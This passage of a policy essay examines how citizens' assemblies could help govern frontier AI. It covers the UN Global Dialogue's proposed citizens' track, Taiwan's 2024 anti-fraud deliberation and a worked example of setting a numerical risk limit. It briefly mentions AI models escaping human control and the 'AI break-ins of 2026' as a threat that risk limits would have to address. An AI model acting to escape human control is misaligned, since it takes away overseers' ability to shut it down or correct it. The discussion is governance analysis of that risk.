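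Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. They would need staff who can check, for example, whether a summary left out a minority's objection.

Limited uses of AI may suit decisions about danger better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a climate assembly of fifty randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district. Other citizens could submit opinions online, which AI sorted and summarised for the members. *Supercooperation* also describes Habermolt, a system from Singapore in which an AI agent argues for each user, who can read what the agent said and correct it. The Seoul design seems better for setting a risk limit, because the members have time to understand the trade-off and still hear from other citizens.

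### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the obvious place to present the results of a global deliberation. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it brings together governments, companies, civil society and researchers each year to exchange good practice and develop common approaches. An independent scientific panel reports to it.

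Tim Davies works at Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for public influence over data and AI. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), written before the Dialogue's first meeting, he urged the organisers to make use of the public's desire to take part. He and three co-authors then published a white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the meeting opened in Geneva.

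The white paper proposes a "citizens' track", a permanent route from local discussions to international decisions. As the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes it, communities would hold their own assemblies on AI and international bodies would engage with the public. The two would be connected by "docking points", places in official processes where leaders hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberations. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary of the white paper, Davies also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and deliberation across borders.

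The docking points matter most, since nobody was obliged to respond to the 2021 Global Assembly on climate. But hearing and considering evidence is still consultation in Arnstein's sense. A docking point would be much stronger if officials had to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

Connected by Data had already set out five templates for global deliberation in a 2024 options paper, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*:

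- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly deliberates on AI
- groups around the world hold a series of linked local dialogues
- a large number of people contribute through online collective-intelligence tools
- organisers of deliberations on other subjects add questions about AI

The first template looks easiest to attach to the UN. The scientific panel publishes an annual report, so a citizens' group would know what it was reviewing and when governments would meet to discuss it. Its members would also start from evidence that no AI company had selected. The independent assembly could choose its own agenda, unlike a group reviewing a report. Adding AI to other deliberations would cost little, but a few hours at the end of a climate assembly would hardly be enough to explain why experts disagree about AI catastrophe.

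#### What the Geneva meeting produced

More than 3,000 people attended the meeting on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The main outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs rather than an agreement between governments. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

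- AI has great promise but also wide-ranging risks
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit
- governments and developers must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

None of the four mentions citizens' assemblies or docking points. The last of them supports "multistakeholder engagement", but in UN meetings that term usually refers to organisations that can send staff to Geneva.

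Even those organisations had limited access. Five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's report that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the UN to help people from poorer countries obtain visas. They also wanted compulsory environmental and human rights impact assessments involving affected communities, and bans or moratoria on AI systems that meaningfully increase the threat from weapons of mass destruction. According to another Global Network Initiative report, discussion groups at a side event in Geneva agreed that international forums had failed to show how outsiders' contributions affected the results.

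The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the campaign for a citizens' track is still at an early stage. Connected by Data is the interim secretariat, and Citizens' Track on AI advertised workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026) describes a new collection of more than 80 cases of participation in AI, which may help organisers avoid repeating past mistakes. A binding role for citizens by May seems unlikely. Governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

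### What Taiwan's experience adds

Tang's best example of deliberation leading to law comes from Taiwan, where social media had filled with fraudulent advertisements, many using faked videos of famous people. In March 2024, the digital ministry, then led by Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they discussed the problem online in groups of about ten while AI transcribed and summarised the discussions. They strongly supported making platforms verify who had paid for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties on platforms.

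This was much faster than most assemblies, which answers the complaint that deliberation cannot keep up with AI. It worked partly because the participants had seen the advertisements, the harm was easy to explain, and few people outside the platforms wanted to protect scammers. The ministry that asked the question could also draft the law. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that polls show only broadly how people judge different proposals. The Taiwanese groups were more useful because they made suggestions that legislators could turn into duties for platforms.

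The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) goes further, recommending tiered access to dangerous capabilities, local control, the right to switch providers and the ability to reverse errors. It says that such practices already run "at state scale in Taiwan". That may be true of public services, but Taiwan does not regulate the companies that build the leading models, so its experience cannot show how a government would restrain one of them. Taiwan could make a foreign platform check its advertisers because the platform wanted to sell advertising there, but it would have much less influence over a training run in Texas.

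### Where a public body could fit into an expert-led plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November 2026, proposes legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

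None of these measures involves the public directly, though voters would choose the government that applied them. Unlike the participatory proposals, the plan includes an authority that could stop a company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

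| Proposal | Who takes part | Who convenes it | What they decide or advise on | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | People who reflect humanity's diversity | Someone independent of companies and governments | The pace of frontier AI | Trust among rivals |
| Landemore's three tiers | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assemblies | AI companies at first, the UN at the end | What AI is for and what it must never do | Reputation and pressure from other countries |
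| Citizens' track | Community assemblies and cross-border groups | Local organisers and international bodies | AI issues in communities and at the UN | A hearing from officials |
| Taiwan's 2024 exercise | About 450 people chosen from volunteers | The digital ministry | Fraudulent advertisements | Advice, which legislators largely followed |
| Amodei's plan | Companies, evaluators and officials | Government | Whether training is too dangerous | Power to block it |

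A public body could make its main contribution before any model reaches the regulator, by helping to set the limit on acceptable risk. An official who blocks a training run needs a standard for deciding that the risk is too high. Under the EU Code, a company writes that standard itself. A legislature could instead ask a group chosen by lot to recommend a risk tolerance, vote on the recommendation, and require the regulator to apply the result. This would partly answer Sacks's complaint, because the companies would no longer set the limit.

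The same group could help with emergencies. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests assemblies set the bounds of emergency action in advance, so that officials can respond quickly within them. Members might say, for example, how long the government could shut down a model that hospitals used, and what it would owe the patients. The essay also has assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly that had set the limit would be well placed to ask why a regulator had allowed a company to exceed it.

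Members of a public body that set risk limits for frontier AI would need time to learn the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative people from across one country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included drafts by AI companies. The long term and the briefing would suit a body that set risk limits, but choosing from other people's drafts would not, because members could reject the proposed limits only by picking others from the same list.

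### A worked example

Suppose an assembly accepts an added chance of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that AI models will help someone cause an event with mass casualties (the numbers here are invented). Before agreeing to this limit, members should hear that it amounts to about 1 in 200 over fifty years, and discuss what they would gain by accepting it.

Experts then turn the limit into something they can compare with their evidence about a model. If the attempts are independent and the chances are small:

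added chance per year ≈ serious attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt

With ten serious attempts a year, the model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success. But the experts disagree about how much it adds.

| Expert's estimate of the added chance per attempt | Added chance per year | Compared with the assembly's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth of it |
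| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at it |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | 100 times over it |

The limit does not determine whether the company may release the model, because the lowest risk estimate puts the model well within the limit, while the highest implies that releasing it would be reckless.

The limit is still useful because it helps people see which disagreements matter. Two experts who estimate the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 200,000 do not need to resolve their disagreement, since both figures are within the limit. An experiment that could distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 1,000 would be worth a long delay. The limit also determines how good the safeguards have to be. If the highest estimate is right, they would have to stop at least 99% of the help the model gives to attackers to bring the risk down to the limit.

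The assembly would also have to decide how to combine expert estimates that disagree. Suppose nine experts give the lowest estimate and one gives the highest. The median is 1 in a million per attempt, so the model passes. The average is about 1 in 10,000 per attempt, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the limit, so the model fails. Further testing of the model cannot settle whether to use the median or the average. That choice depends on how much weight a lone pessimist should have when a mistake could kill many people, and members of the public are entitled to a view on that.

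They could adopt a rule for cases where credible estimates fall on both sides of the limit. The company might have to restrict the model to a small group of vetted users, for instance, until it had better safeguards or evidence. A company that wanted to go ahead would at least have to say which estimate it was relying on. None of the frameworks SaferAI studied sets a risk tolerance fully in numbers, so outsiders cannot currently hold a company to one.

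The formula has limits. If the model attracts more attackers and attempts rise to 20 a year, the permitted increase per attempt halves. Several companies could each stay within the limit but exceed it together, so the regulator would have to consider their combined effect. Nobody can sensibly count yearly "attempts" by models to escape human control. For that danger, the assembly could instead set conditions, such as requiring outside evaluators to agree that the developer could shut the model down.

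### Secrecy and speed

Much of the secrecy problem goes away if an assembly sets limits on risk and specialists measure it. An assembly can decide how much risk of an epidemic it will accept without seeing a recipe for a pathogen. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* warns that sharing the details of a technical incident with an assembly could create new dangers, so it leaves diagnosis to specialists.

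Secrecy matters more when an assembly reviews a decision afterwards, because its members would rely on a summary that could leave out awkward facts. A few members could obtain security clearance, or outside reviewers could read the full evidence and report whether the summary was fair, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Neither arrangement would let the public check everything, but members could at least say publicly that they had been denied information.

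The 2021 Global Assembly deliberated for 77 days, which would fit within Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, but organisers would need months to prepare first. A standing body would be better. It would set limits in advance and review them every year or two, and it would need a way to meet early if something important changed. The AI break-ins of 2026, for example, would have been a good reason to reconsider any limit on escape that members had set in 2025.

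Landemore would rather have an imperfect draft now and improve it later. This is reasonable for broad principles but riskier for a numerical limit. Companies would build their tests and business plans around the first number, which might then be very hard to lower.

### Who convenes it, and who has to listen

Whoever convenes an assembly can influence it through the question, the speakers and the budget. Landemore's August plan is especially open to this influence because it asks AI companies to provide the users, the models and much of the money. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies don't end up owning the process they started, but their models would have written the first draft before the UN took over. Tech Policy Press' council has a similar weakness, since experts from government and industry would prepare its training materials.

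The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wants civil society to set up an alternative, on the grounds that rules can restrain powerful organisations only if someone independent of them does the writing. But an independent assembly may be ignored, as nobody had promised to answer the Swiss assembly's proposals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about sortition and deliberation have already inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. Company funding does not make the research wrong, but it is a reason to be careful when companies prefer assemblies to unions, lawsuits or elections.

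A legislature could reduce the problem by fixing the budget for several years and letting a committee of people with opposing views agree on the speakers. Members should also be able to change the question and to conclude that companies should not build something at all.

Inequality between countries is harder to deal with. If a global assembly of 100 matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States, although American companies build most of the leading models. Allocating seats by population is fair to individuals, but the US government could easily ignore a body in which Americans had so little say. Extra seats for Americans would give more influence to the country that already has the most power.

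People in different places may also accept different levels of risk. Someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest hospital might accept more risk for faster medical progress than someone with good health care. Landemore would publish regional results instead of a single global average, which is honest, but a pandemic would cross borders whatever each region had agreed to. If Europeans accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 and Indians accepted 1 in 1,000, somebody would still have to choose between them, and no proposal here has a good rule for doing so. For now, it seems more realistic to begin with national assemblies in countries that regulate frontier developers, and to have them hear from people elsewhere who would share the danger.

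Most of the global proposals also have no binding force. Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Landemore accepts that many signatories violate the declaration daily, but argues that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That threat would work against small countries but would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

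A norm meant to prevent an irreversible accident may come too late if it takes decades to form. National law could take effect sooner. If a legislature adopted a risk limit proposed by a citizens' assembly, the law could require a regulator to publish its reasons before letting a company exceed that limit, and people could challenge those reasons in court. The assembly should not have the final word, because its members are chosen by lot and voters cannot remove them. Elected legislators could still reject the limit, but they would have to vote on it and explain to their constituents why they would accept more risk.
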